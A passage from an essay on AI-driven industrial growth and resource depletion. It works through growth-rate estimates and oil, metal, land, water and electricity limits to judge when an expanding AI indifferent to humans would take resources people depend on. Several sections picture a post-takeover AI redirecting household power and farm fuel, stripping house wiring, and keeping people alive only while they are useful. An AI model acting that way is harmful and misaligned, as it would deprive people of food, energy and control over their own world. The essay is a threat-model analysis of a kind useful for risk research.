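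Robots and computing subtract little because they would be cheap compared with the workers they replace. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000. If it works nearly around the clock, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including the building, power and cooling, and would replace more than 100 workers. The number of workers depends on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, which could be wrong by a factor of about 100 in either direction.

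In Binder's tables, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, a drop of more than 40 percent, although he writes that such an increase would not affect the rate significantly. At the lower rate, the economy would still double every 18 months.

Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing, and the faster the rest of the economy grows, the more output is lost to the delay. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because materials arrive throughout the work, an average wait of six months means about a year of construction. That is ambitious for industry as a whole, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

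The lowest growth rate in the table, 0.32, assumes that people prefer to consume part of the output rather than reinvest it. In a simpler version of the same idea, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. An indifferent AI would have no consumers to supply, so 0.59 is the better guide to its growth, unless it used much of its output for something other than industry.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 countries. The result was 0.39 a year for Germany, 0.68 for France and 0.54 on average, so the finding doesn't depend on anything specific to American industry.

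### Getting from today's economy to rapid growth

The economy could not grow at these rates immediately, because it currently makes too few of the goods used to produce other goods. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how quickly a planner could change the mix of industries while keeping consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metal output double within months. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already a large part of the economy and cost a lot to expand.

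With plants running around the clock, utilities double their output in 2.4 years if new equipment works immediately, and in about 4 years with realistic delays. If people also consume a share of the growing output, the first doubling takes 4 to 5 years and the second takes roughly half as long. Meanwhile, the number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions.

For an expanding AI, this slow start would be a one-off delay. If Binder's planner reinvests everything beyond present consumption and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, utilities take about 6 years to quadruple their output. With steady growth at 0.59 a year, they would take a little over 2. The slow start therefore adds nearly four years to the lifetimes in the stock table. A stock equal to 1,000 years of present use would last 14 or 15 years from the start of full automation, compared with about 11 under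 steady growth.

Starting with a small automated economy would also lengthen the delay by some years, but not decades. In a simplified version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national output into robot factories each year. If that share is 13 percent, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1 percent, doubling takes about twelve years.

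Binder also lets the planner tear down existing property and reuse the parts, and finds that this saves a few months at most. This is partly because much of the property is housing, which would be of little use to any AI for building factories. Binder also points out that most existing equipment is producing things people need, and his planner is not allowed to lower living standards. An indifferent AI would not observe that limit. It could redirect electricity from people's homes to its factories without demolishing anything, and electricity is what the planner has most trouble expanding. Binder's finding therefore probably understates what such an AI would gain by taking things from people early on.

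### Faster methods of production

The rates so far are for an industry that keeps using the methods of 2017, which suited an economy with expensive workers and low interest rates. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets the methods change, without assuming any new technology.

An automated mine needs no offices or driver's cabs. Equipment can also be cheaper and wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would still be running after the economy had grown a billionfold, when its output would be a negligible share of the total. Some older methods also become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill needed far more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, and robots would make that labour cheap. Together these changes raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.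 At a rate of 2, a stock that would last 1,000 years at present use runs out in less than four.

The fourth part is about what better technology could do, and it concentrates on energy because that is the tightest constraint on growth. Its main measure is energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. Suppose a solar panel takes 600 units of energy to make and produces 20 units a day, so its payback time is 30 days. An economy that ran on such panels could grow by at most one thirtieth a day, so it would need at least three weeks to double, even if energy were the only constraint.

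Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Most of their material is there to help them survive decades outdoors. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a system designed to last one year, with panels made of thin plastic film that unrolls across the ground, batteries made mostly of iron, and aluminium power lines. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, this system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Binder then adds the energy needed to build the factories and the time that construction and transport take, and gets a shortest doubling time for the energy supply of between ten days and a month.

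This is an upper limit on the growth of one sector. Binder considers mining and smelting unlikely to slow growth much, but he is less sure about robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains. The design also relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. It shows that energy alone would not rule out monthly doubling, but not whether the rest of industry could keep up.

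### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar estimate similar speeds with a rougher method in their research note for Forethought. They divide the growth of automated industry into three stages.

In the first stage, AIs direct human workers, perhaps using cameras and earpieces to watch a job and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better work by individuals could double physical output, better management could triple it, and an influx of former office workers could double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. An AI that took over at this stage would still depend on human labor, even if it cared little about people.

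In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. American manufacturing produces about $1 of value a year for every $2 of physical capital, which suggests that the capital could copy itself in about two years. Better management by AIs might shorten this to a year or less.

As a check, they calculate that a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But rapid growth would require new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive, so they lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it again because AI would replace engineers and managers. They settle on an initial doubling time of about a year, although their appendix ends with a more cautious "a few years". Binder's more detailed calculation gives a doubling time close to one year.

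Growth then speeds up as robots become cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries as production grew, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things can be faster to build. Davidson and Hadshar forecast doublings in days or weeks at this stage because some living things already multiply that fast. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

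The biological comparison is suggestive at best, because fruit flies grow on food that other organisms have already made and don't need to smelt metals such as aluminium. The case for some acceleration is stronger, because costs have fallen with experience in many industries.

Even moderate acceleration in growth greatly shortens the time a resource lasts. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings until it reaches 11 days. A stock worth 1,000 years of present use then lasts about 5.7 years. A stock a thousand times larger lasts about 6.1 years, so the extra material delays exhaustion by less than six months.

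### The case for slower growth

Many economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), where "explosive" means growth of 30 percent a year or more. They found that many objections lack numbers. For example, someone may say that limited land or energy will hold growth back without calculating how much growth would still be possible. They concluded that explosive growth is hard to rule out but far from certain.

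History can support either the sceptics or those who expect much faster growth, depending on how far back one looks. Magnus Vinding argues in *The future of growth* (2017) that growth may already have peaked. The world economy grew by about 6 percent a year in 1965, but by only about 3 percent after its size had doubled three more times. In earlier times, three doublings had usually brought faster growth. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding also discusses, looks at a longer history in which growth has several times jumped to a much higher rate. Hanson expects another jump within about 70 years, after which the economy would double every one or two weeks.

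Binder argues that slow growth since the 1960s is limited evidence about a fully automated economy, because no past economy could manufacture its own workers. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. There is little point in building factories that nobody can staff, but robots would remove that obstacle.

Another argument for slow growth is that ideas are getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) reports that research productivity in the United States has been halving every 13 years. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, Besiroglu explains that some economists expect fast growth because an idea, unlike a building, does not become scarce when more people use it, so a larger research effort can make the whole economy more productive. *The Limits to (Explosive)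 Growth* warns that models of explosive growth are fragile. If doubling the machines always doubles output, growth never slows, but if each doubling adds even a little less than the one before, growth eventually fades.

The point about research does not affect Binder's estimate, which assumes no research. The warning about diminishing returns is harder to dismiss, because an automated economy could double its factories, robots and computers together, but not the Earth's ore, land or capacity to shed heat. Binder's calculation allows for worsening ore, but not for limits on land or heat.

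The Foundation for American Innovation also doubts that demand would keep up, because humans are the final customers. If the owners of industry spent all their income on more industry, it argues, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. A commenter under *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the same objection by asking who would be buying a car every other day. Another replied that someone who built automated factories on an alien planet would not need the native animals to want the products.

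The objection is plausible for an economy that humans still run, although Binder expects states and companies to keep investing to stay ahead of each other. It is very weak for an indifferent AI, which could want more factories for its own purposes and would not need to sell anything.

Some jobs might also resist automation. Binder calculates that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, that growth would take about five years. He expects AIs to have automated the remaining tasks by then. During those years, even an AI indifferent to humans would have a practical reason to keep many skilled people alive.

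Computer chips might hold growth back for longer. A commenter on Binder's series thought chip production could quite possibly become the bottleneck, perhaps only after four or so doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the physical capital an automated economy needs, and that planners could make up for long waits by building more plants. But input-output tables show what a chip plant costs and are much less useful for judging how hard it is to build a hundred at once. The commenter's concern seems reasonable, at least for the first several doublings.

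Regulation is probably the most effective way to slow growth while humans are in charge. Binder thinks it would not stop growth, because robot factories could be built almost anywhere and the places that allowed them would grow rich. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with him, describes annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. After a takeover, human regulators would have no power over the AI. Earlier rules could still matter, because if they had kept the robot industry small, it would have to double more times before the AI needed the resources humans use.

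In a forum repost of the interview, Vasco Grilo (2026) objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. The objection is correct, and Binder more or less concedes it. He writes that anyone who predicts slow growth is predicting that full automation will not happen, which "may be right" but is a claim about technology. His growth rates are also maximums, because they assume that a planner directs every industry towards growth and makes no serious mistakes.

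The objection matters most to someone who wants to know whether humans will ever face an expanding AI. If such an AI exists and controls industry, most of the uncertainty about automation has already been resolved, and the remaining uncertainty is how close its growth would come to the maximum rate. An AI whose resource use grew at half of Binder's 0.59 a year would use up a stock worth 1,000 years of present use in about 19 years.

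## Oil, gas and metals

Metals and fossil fuels are finite, and some deposits cost far more to extract from than others, so depletion theory should fit them better than it fits farmland or sunlight. If the theory does fit, their prices should have risen over the decades, because the scarcity rent in the price grows at the discount rate. A rent that grows 3 percent a year is about 20 times as large after a century.

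### Three centuries of mineral prices

Adjusted for inflation, the prices of most minerals have fluctuated widely but have not trended upward, according to *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth* (Schwerhoff and Stuermer, 2015, revised 2019), which covers 65 minerals and fuels from 1700 to 2018. Over that period, yearly extraction rose from 3.3 million tonnes to 21 billion, more than 6,000-fold, while the world economy grew about 190-fold. Oil and gas have cost more since the 1970s. Schwerhoff and Stuermer think this probably reflects changes in who controlled supply, including the power of the oil cartel OPEC.

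*From Boom to Bust* (Jacks 2013) finds more of an upward trend. Oil, natural gas and precious metals have become more expensive since 1900, and copper since 1950, while iron ore, aluminium, lead and zinc have become cheaper. The results differ partly because Schwerhoff and Stuermer's index counts a minor mineral as heavily as oil, whereas Jacks weights each commodity by the value of its production. An update, *From boom to bust* (Jacks 2024), estimates that commodities as a whole, including crops, became 41 percent more expensive between 1900 and 2023. That is 0.28 percent a year, far below any ordinary discount rate, so the simple prediction fails on either index.

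One explanation is that scarcity rent was never a large part of the price. Knowledge Problem's *Hotelling Takedown* quotes Rob Hart and Daniel Spiro, who concluded in 2011 that these rents have been marginal for oil and coal. If $1 of a $50 barrel is rent, and the rent grows 3 percent a year, the barrel costs only about 3 percent more after 30 years.

New discoveries also hold prices down. *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (2022) shows that the price should rise at the rate of interest on average across all possible outcomes, but more slowly while unexplored ground remains, as it always has so far.

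Hotelling may not have expected his rule to describe mines. According to CNRS's *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool in the economics*, Roberto Ferreira da Cunha and Antoine Missemer studied his drafts and letters and concluded that he devised the rule by 1924 for abstract assets.

The cheapest-first order rests on a separate argument, so the rule's failure to predict prices does not count against it. Mined copper ore averaged about 2 percent copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5 percent today. Mining the best ore first would produce this decline, although better technology also contributed by making poor ore worth mining.

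### Why poorer ore has not meant dearer metal

Schwerhoff and Stuermer explain the flat prices with two trends that cancel out. Their model approximates the amount of metal at grade *O* (the share of the rock that is metal) as *δ*/*O*, where *δ* is larger for more common metals. A narrow band of grades around 0.5 percent therefore holds ten times as much metal as an equally narrow band around 5 percent. The total from pure metal down to the lowest workable grade *O** is −*δ* ln *O**, so each halving of that grade, such as from 2 percent to 1 percent or from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, adds the same amount of metal.

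Better technology lowers the workable grade, but with diminishing returns. In the model, *O** = e^(−*μN*), where *N* is the level of technology and *μ* measures how much each improvement helps. If one round of research lowers the workable grade from 2 percent to 1 percent, the next lowers it only to 0.5 percent. But the total amount of metal within reach is *δμN*, which grows in proportion to the level of technology. Each round costs the same and opens up the same amount of metal, so the price stays flat.

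If minerals stay cheap no matter how much industry uses, an expanding AI might go a long time without needing metal that people already have.

However, the record covers only slow growth. Extraction doubled between 12 and 13 times in those 318 years. At 0.59 a year, the rate Binder calculated for a fully automated economy, it would double that many times in 15 years. To keep costs flat, prospectors, engineers and mine builders, or the machines that replaced them, would have to work about 20 times as fast. AIs might manage that, but the record is weak evidence that they would.

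No technology could keep up with rapid growth in resource use for long. By Schwerhoff and Stuermer's figures, the Earth's crust contains about 1.5 million billion tonnes of copper, enough for some 65 million years at the present rate of use. If use grew at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year (about 80% annually), the copper would last 30 years.

### How much depletion would slow an automated economy

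*The AI Industrial Explosion* tests the effect of depletion by assuming that mines and wells need more equipment for each unit they produce, and then recalculating how fast the economy can grow. With no depletion and no construction delays, the growth rate is 0.788 a year. The table shows what it falls to when some mines or wells need 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as much equipment:

| What becomes harder to extract | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
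|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |
| Coal | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.747 | 0.706 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.410 | 0.233 |
| All mining and drilling | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.320 | 0.166 |

Metals make little difference to how fast the economy grows because mining is a small industry, about 1 percent of output according to Binder. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, the economy would take about two weeks longer to double. Oil and gas matter much more because far more capital goes into extracting them.

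The higher multipliers are also unrealistic for most metals. Over the first several doublings of the economy, Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times. Together these would lower the growth rate by about 0.02, or less if industry used scarce metals more sparingly. His estimates for individual metals, without new technology, are:

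| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Iron is the most important metal because a fast-growing economy is largely made of steel. The poorest iron ores contain about half as much iron as the richest, so falling grades can't raise the cost by much. Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, and electricity limits its production, since each tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours.

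Dysprosium, which helps magnets in motors withstand heat, is among the most difficult metals to obtain. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so a miner has to dig up and process 50 to 100 tonnes of them for each tonne of dysprosium. An AI could do that and throw the rest away, or use weaker magnets.

Some of the extra supply is far from where people live. Lumps of ore on one stretch of the Pacific floor contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the world's reserves on land (the nickel that companies can extract profitably today). According to Binder, nobody had mined the lumps commercially by 2025, mainly because the international rules were unfinished. After a takeover, an AI could ignore the rules and mine the lumps without taking anything people need to live.

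### When an AI would want the oil that people use

People have extracted about 1,572 billion barrels of oil. Binder estimates that roughly a third of that, 500 billion barrels, went into making today's buildings, machines and other capital. On the same estimate, building that much capital again would take another 500 billion barrels, plus 200 to 500 billion for transport, chemicals and other uses in the meantime. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels are left.

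An economy four times as large as today's would need additional capital equal to three times today's stock. Building that capital would by itself use up all 1,500 billion barrels of oil. With the other uses included, the oil would run out when the economy reached between 2.5 and 3.1 times its present size. This may be why *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a fourfold limit in one place and roughly a twofold limit in another.

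In Binder's model of the transition to rapid growth, electricity and other utilities double their output in about four years and quadruple it in about six. If the whole economy grew that fast, the oil would run out roughly five to six years after full automation began.

An AI probably couldn't pump the oil that fast. Using it all in six years would take 250 billion barrels a year, about seven times present output. A lot of oil would therefore still be underground after six years, but the AI's demand for oil would exceed the wells' output almost from the beginning.

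The world produces about 100 million barrels of oil a day. Binder puts the break-even price at $27 a barrel for onshore fields in the Middle East, $55 for American shale, $65 for oil sands and $90 for the Arctic, and finds that costs climb steeply above 110 million barrels a day. If demand doubled every four years, it would pass that level in about seven months. An expanding AI would then have to choose between opening more expensive fields and taking oil from people.

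Existing wells, pipelines and refineries supply fuel for people's cars, lorries and tractors. An AI would have to outbid drivers for that fuel before a takeover, but afterward it could redirect the fuel to itself, which would take much less effort than drilling in the Arctic. The AI and people would therefore be competing for oil within about a year of rapid growth, while most of the remaining oil was still in the ground.

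An AI might avoid the problem by running on electricity. Binder calculates how fast an automated economy could grow with different energy sources, using projected costs for 2030:

| Energy source | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, with no depletion | 0.79 a year |
| Fossil fuels, when oil and gas need 5 times the equipment | 0.58 a year |
| Nuclear power | 0.50 a year |
| Solar power with four hours of storage | 0.45 a year |

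With this technology, an AI that wanted to grow quickly would keep using oil and gas even after they became several times harder to extract. An AI with solar panels like Binder's short-lived plastic ones, which take only days to generate the energy used to make them, would have much less use for people's oil but would want more land.

Gas and coal would last longer than oil. Industry has used 16 percent of the world's recoverable gas, and Binder expects gas shortages when the economy is eight to ten times its present size, seven or eight years after full automation began. Recoverable coal exceeds 10,000 billion tonnes, and 400 billion tonnes have been mined so far. Factories can already turn both into liquid fuel, at a higher cost than refining oil, so the limit on burning them may be the warming they cause.

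### Oil, gas and the food supply

People could survive without most of the oil they use now, but they could not easily do without the oil that helps to grow and move food. Diesel runs most of the world's tractors, harvesters and lorries, and ships burn heavier oil to carry grain between continents.

Factories make nitrogen fertiliser from ammonia, and most of the hydrogen in the ammonia comes from natural gas, or from coal in China. Roughly half the world's people depend on food grown with nitrogen fertiliser. Refineries and gas plants also supply most of the sulphur used to make phosphate fertiliser.

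Farm machinery uses only a few percent of the oil the world uses each year, perhaps a billion barrels. If an AI left people 5 percent of the remaining oil, they would have 75 billion barrels. That could run today's farm machinery for about 75 years, or less if people also used the oil to transport food to cities.

A sudden loss of supply is therefore more dangerous than depletion. If farmers could not get diesel at planting or harvest time, they would lose a large part of that year's crop, and the world's grain stocks would last a few months. Oil still in the ground would not help if people had no way to pump and refine it.

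Substitutes exist for nearly all of this. Electric motors can drive tractors and lorries, and factories can make ammonia using hydrogen from water and electricity. Replacing the old equipment would take decades at the pace of human industry, because tractors and ships often last more than 20 years. An automated economy could do it in a few years, because the world's farm machinery would be a small share of production for factories whose output doubled every year or so.

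But an indifferent AI would have no reason to build tractors for people. Humans would have to switch to electric ones before a takeover, or keep control of some automated factories afterward. They would then depend on electricity instead of oil, and an expanding AI would also need electricity.

### Metal already in use

People keep most of the metal they extract, unlike oil, which they burn. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in buildings, power lines and machines, according to Binder. Doubling the world's capital would therefore take about 800 million tonnes more, which is 35 years of mining at the present 23 million tonnes a year. Mines would have to produce almost nine times as much as they do now to supply it in four years, and 29 times as much to supply it in 1.2 years, Binder's doubling time once growth is steady.

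Demand for copper is already rising on a smaller scale. According to the Payne Institute's *Energy and Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 article on the Colorado School of Mines site, AI data centres are likely to strain mineral supplies mainly through power equipment and less through chips.

Copper reserves are about 980 million tonnes. They would run out four to five years after full automation begins, soon after the economy first doubles. Including undiscovered deposits, there may be 5 to 6 billion tonnes, enough for about three doublings, or seven to eight years. These dates assume that industry keeps using copper as it does now.

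So an AI would have a reason to look at the copper in people's homes and power grids, of which there is almost as much as in all the reserves. It is not always richer than ore. Suppose a house weighs 100 tonnes and contains 200 kilograms of copper, and a car weighs 1.5 tonnes and contains 22 kilograms. The ore figures below are Binder's:

| Source | Copper content | Material to handle per tonne of copper |
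|---|---|---|
| Average ore in 1900 | 2% | 50 tonnes |
| Average ore today | 0.5% | 200 tonnes |
| Ore when the economy is 5 times as large | 0.25% | 400 tonnes |
| Ore when the economy is 10 times as large | 0.15% | 670 tonnes |
| A house, demolished whole | 0.2% | 500 tonnes |
| A car, shredded whole | 1.5% | 70 tonnes |
| Wires pulled out of a house | Nearly 100% | 1 tonne |

A house contains a smaller share of copper by weight than today's ore, but a robot could pull out the copper wires and pipes without crushing the house. This would avoid breaking up and grinding rock, which takes most of the energy used to produce copper from ore. Aluminium scrap saves energy at the smelter, because melting it takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make new metal. Where labour was cheap and owners couldn't object, scrap would usually be a better source of metal than ore.

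The metal in things people already use may matter less than it seems to. A working power line is usually worth more than the metal in it, so the AI would probably keep the grid running and redirect the electricity. It would be more likely to strip things it had no use for, such as private cars and house wiring.

The other reason is that people own only about enough metal for one doubling. If an AI took all of it during the first doubling, that would meet most of its need for new metal. By the fifth doubling, the same metal would meet about a sixteenth of the need, and by the tenth about a five-hundredth. An AI that left people's metal alone in the early years would have less and less reason to take it later, unless clearing the land was useful in itself.

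### How steeply the cost of poor ore could rise

Pessimists about minerals argue that energy will limit extraction well before the amount of metal in the ground does. When the ore grade halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. In Chile, average copper grades fell by 25 percent between 2003 and 2013, while the mines' energy use rose by 46 percent. The mines also produced more copper, so energy use per tonne of copper rose by less.

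Studies that Binder cites differ on how steeply energy use rises as ore grade falls. Fizaine and Court compared 34 metals and found that total energy per tonne of metal rises by only about half each time the grade halves, because smelting takes the same energy regardless of grade. Koppelaar and Koppelaar looked only at mining and milling and found a steeper rise, since poorer ore needs finer grinding. Binder chooses a figure in between and assumes that energy per tonne doubles with each halving.

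The geologist Brian Skinner made a stronger argument in 1976. In ore with more than about 0.1 percent copper, the metal sits in separate mineral grains, and a mill can crush the rock and float the grains out. Below that grade, single copper atoms are scattered through the crystals of ordinary rock. Extracting them requires breaking down the rock chemically, which takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy per tonne. If Skinner was right, most of the copper in the crust is out of practical reach, and Schwerhoff and Stuermer's smooth curve stops just below the grades that industry now mines. Binder's tenfold economy would already be using ore close to the 0.1 percent threshold, and he warns that his estimates probably don't hold there.

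The barrier remains unproven. Schwerhoff and Stuermer cite Michael Gerst, who studied copper deposits and could neither confirm nor refute it. The barrier also applies only to scarce metals such as copper, nickel, zinc and gold. Iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium and titanium have no such barrier, and an economy could make most of its structures and machines from them.

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, and most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large. An AI would therefore switch to aluminium long before it started dissolving ordinary rock to get copper.

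Energy systems can also use less copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that covering all the land on Earth with its thin solar panels would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, roughly as much as in all the deposits miners could hope to find. An AI that built them would run out of land and copper at about the same time.

The pessimists may well be right about copper, but that does not mean a shortage of metal would stop an expanding AI. As the remaining ore got poorer, the AI would have more reason to take metal people already use, such as the wiring in their houses, at least until it had rebuilt its industry around aluminium.

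## Farmland, fresh water and electricity

An AI that ran its industry on solar power instead of oil would need land for the panels. Flat, sunny ground near a road and a power line suits a solar plant, and much of that land is already farmed. An AI could also use existing power stations, reservoirs and water mains instead of building its own.

Data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, already compete with people for land, water and electricity. So far this is ordinary market competition, in which human companies own the data centres and pay for what they use. It can show how soon AI's demand reaches resources people use, but it is not evidence that an AI would take them by force.

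### Electricity use today

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, which would be 3 percent of world demand. Their use grew 17 percent in 2025, and at that rate it would double in a little over four years. Use by AI-focused data centres grew 50 percent, and at that rate it would double in under two years.

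World electricity demand rose by about 800 TWh in 2025, according to the agency's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Data centres accounted for only 70 TWh of that, but for about half the growth in the United States. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. They expect the share to reach 11.8 percent in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. The Energy Institute's figure for 2025, reported by McCarthy (2026), is much higher, at nearly 313 TWh, and a single year of growth probably doesn't explain the gap.

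Developers who face a long wait for a grid connection can build their own gas-fired power stations. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply then requires generating capacity 30 to 70 percent above the data centre's demand, and finds that the grid is the preferred option for most data centres. An existing system that people share is usually cheaper to use than a new private one, so AI adds to the demand on shared systems early.

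### Effects on household bills

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states. PJM holds auctions to pay power station owners to be available in a future year. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auction price rose from $29 to $333 per megawatt per day.

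PJM's independent market monitor attributes much of the increase to data centres. It calculates that they added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to wholesale costs in the first seven months of 2026, or 9 percent of the total (Utility Dive, 2026). A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 a month extra if its supplier passed on the whole amount. The monitor also attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges over four auctions to data centres (Utility Dive, 2026).

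Customers are paying partly for data centres that have not been built yet. Utility Dive reported that planned data centres accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in costs that the monitor attributed to the industry in the December 2025 auction. In November 2026, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next auction (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

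The national evidence is mixed. Household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, but Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute the rise to many causes, including old equipment, storms, wildfires and the price of gas. Between 2019 and 2024, prices generally rose less in states where demand grew faster. Wholesale prices near data centres are up to 20 percent higher than prices more than 150 miles away, though this correlation may partly reflect where companies choose to build.

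Two studies that looked more directly at cause and effect reached different results. A working paper from Georgia Tech, described in E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), found a small average increase in rates after the first data centre arrived in a county. EPRI (2026), a research institute of the power industry, found that doubling data centre capacity lowered household prices by 3.5 percent for a fixed level of demand. EPRI compared places using a 1947 plan for American highways, reasoning that it helps predict where data centres are but otherwise has little to do with today's electricity prices. The data centres in the EPRI study date from 2015 to 2024, so it mostly covers the years before the recent surge.

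A large new customer can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a town's grid costs $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so everyone pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 250 million. If the extra power costs 5 cents a kilowatt-hour to supply, the average cost falls to 9 cents, because the data centre helps to pay for the existing wires. If the extra power requires new plants and lines and costs 20 cents, the average rises to 12 cents, and households pay more unless the regulator charges the data centre for the difference.

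It is well established that data centres have raised costs in PJM's auctions, but their effect on the average American bill is uncertain, and they may have lowered it until recently. An expanding AI would resemble the 20-cent case much more than the 5-cent one, because its demand would soon use up any spare capacity. In Binder's model of an automated economy, the electricity supply takes about four years to double.

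### Water and land around data centres

The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, reports that individual data centres take from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons of water a day, and that a typical one consumes 74 percent of what it takes. Power stations that supply data centres often use more water than the data centres themselves. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici estimate that 472 large American data centres account for about 300 billion litres a year, about three-quarters of it through electricity generation (Salata Institute, *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers*, 2026).

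Data centres take about 0.3 percent of the public water supply in the United States, according to the University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*. Legis1's summary of a July 2026 Congressional Research Service report gives a much higher figure, about 2 percent of all the water the country consumes. That looks about ten times too high, because Americans consume roughly 100 billion gallons a day, and the 300 billion litres that data centres consume in a year is only about 0.2 billion gallons a day, or 0.2 percent. The federal government collects no comprehensive data that would settle the matter.

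Yearly totals also don't show how much water data centres use on the days when it is scarcest. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) explains that data centres with evaporative cooling use most of their water in the hottest weather, when a large one can take more than a million gallons a day. Some planned sites may take 8 million gallons a day, about as much as 100,000 Americans use at home. Most of this water is treated drinking water from the local public system. As with the grid, developers first use the pipes and treatment plants that a town has already paid for.

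Data centres worldwide consumed 4.5 trillion litres of water in 2025, according to United Nations University figures in Zawya. The university projects 9.3 trillion litres for 2030 (Data Centre Review, *UN warns AI data centres cannot be judged on carbon alone*, 2026). UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) compares the 2030 figure to the basic domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa. The comparison is correct but makes the total sound larger than it is, because it allows each person only about 20 litres a day. People withdraw around 4,000 trillion litres of fresh water a year, mostly for irrigation, and 9.3 trillion is about 0.2 percent of that.

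Fresh water also has a substitute in desalinated seawater, which takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre to produce. Replacing all the fresh water people withdraw would take about 14,000 TWh a year, half of the world's present electricity. For an AI with a hundred times today's electricity, that would be half a percent of its supply. The AI would still have to build the plants and pump the water inland, so competition for water is likely to be worst early on and far from the coast.

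The university projects a land footprint of more than 14,500 square kilometres in 2030. UN India's *AI’s environmental costs threaten water, land and climate* explains that this includes land for power generation and supply chains. The total equals only 0.03 percent of the world's farmland. Fortune (2026) reports that many American communities oppose new data centres because of their power demands, water use and effect on property values. There appear to be no official figures on how much farmland data centres have displaced, so the opposition is much better documented than any loss of food production.

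### How people could be outbid

People can lose access to food or power without violence if someone else can pay more. Suppose a hectare grows five tonnes of wheat a year, which sell for $200 a tonne. Seed, fuel and machinery cost $600, so a farmer can afford at most $400 a year in rent. Solar panels on the same hectare would produce 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, worth $30,000, and would cost $27,000 a year to own and run. A solar company can therefore offer up to $3,000 a year in rent, so the landowner leases the field to it.

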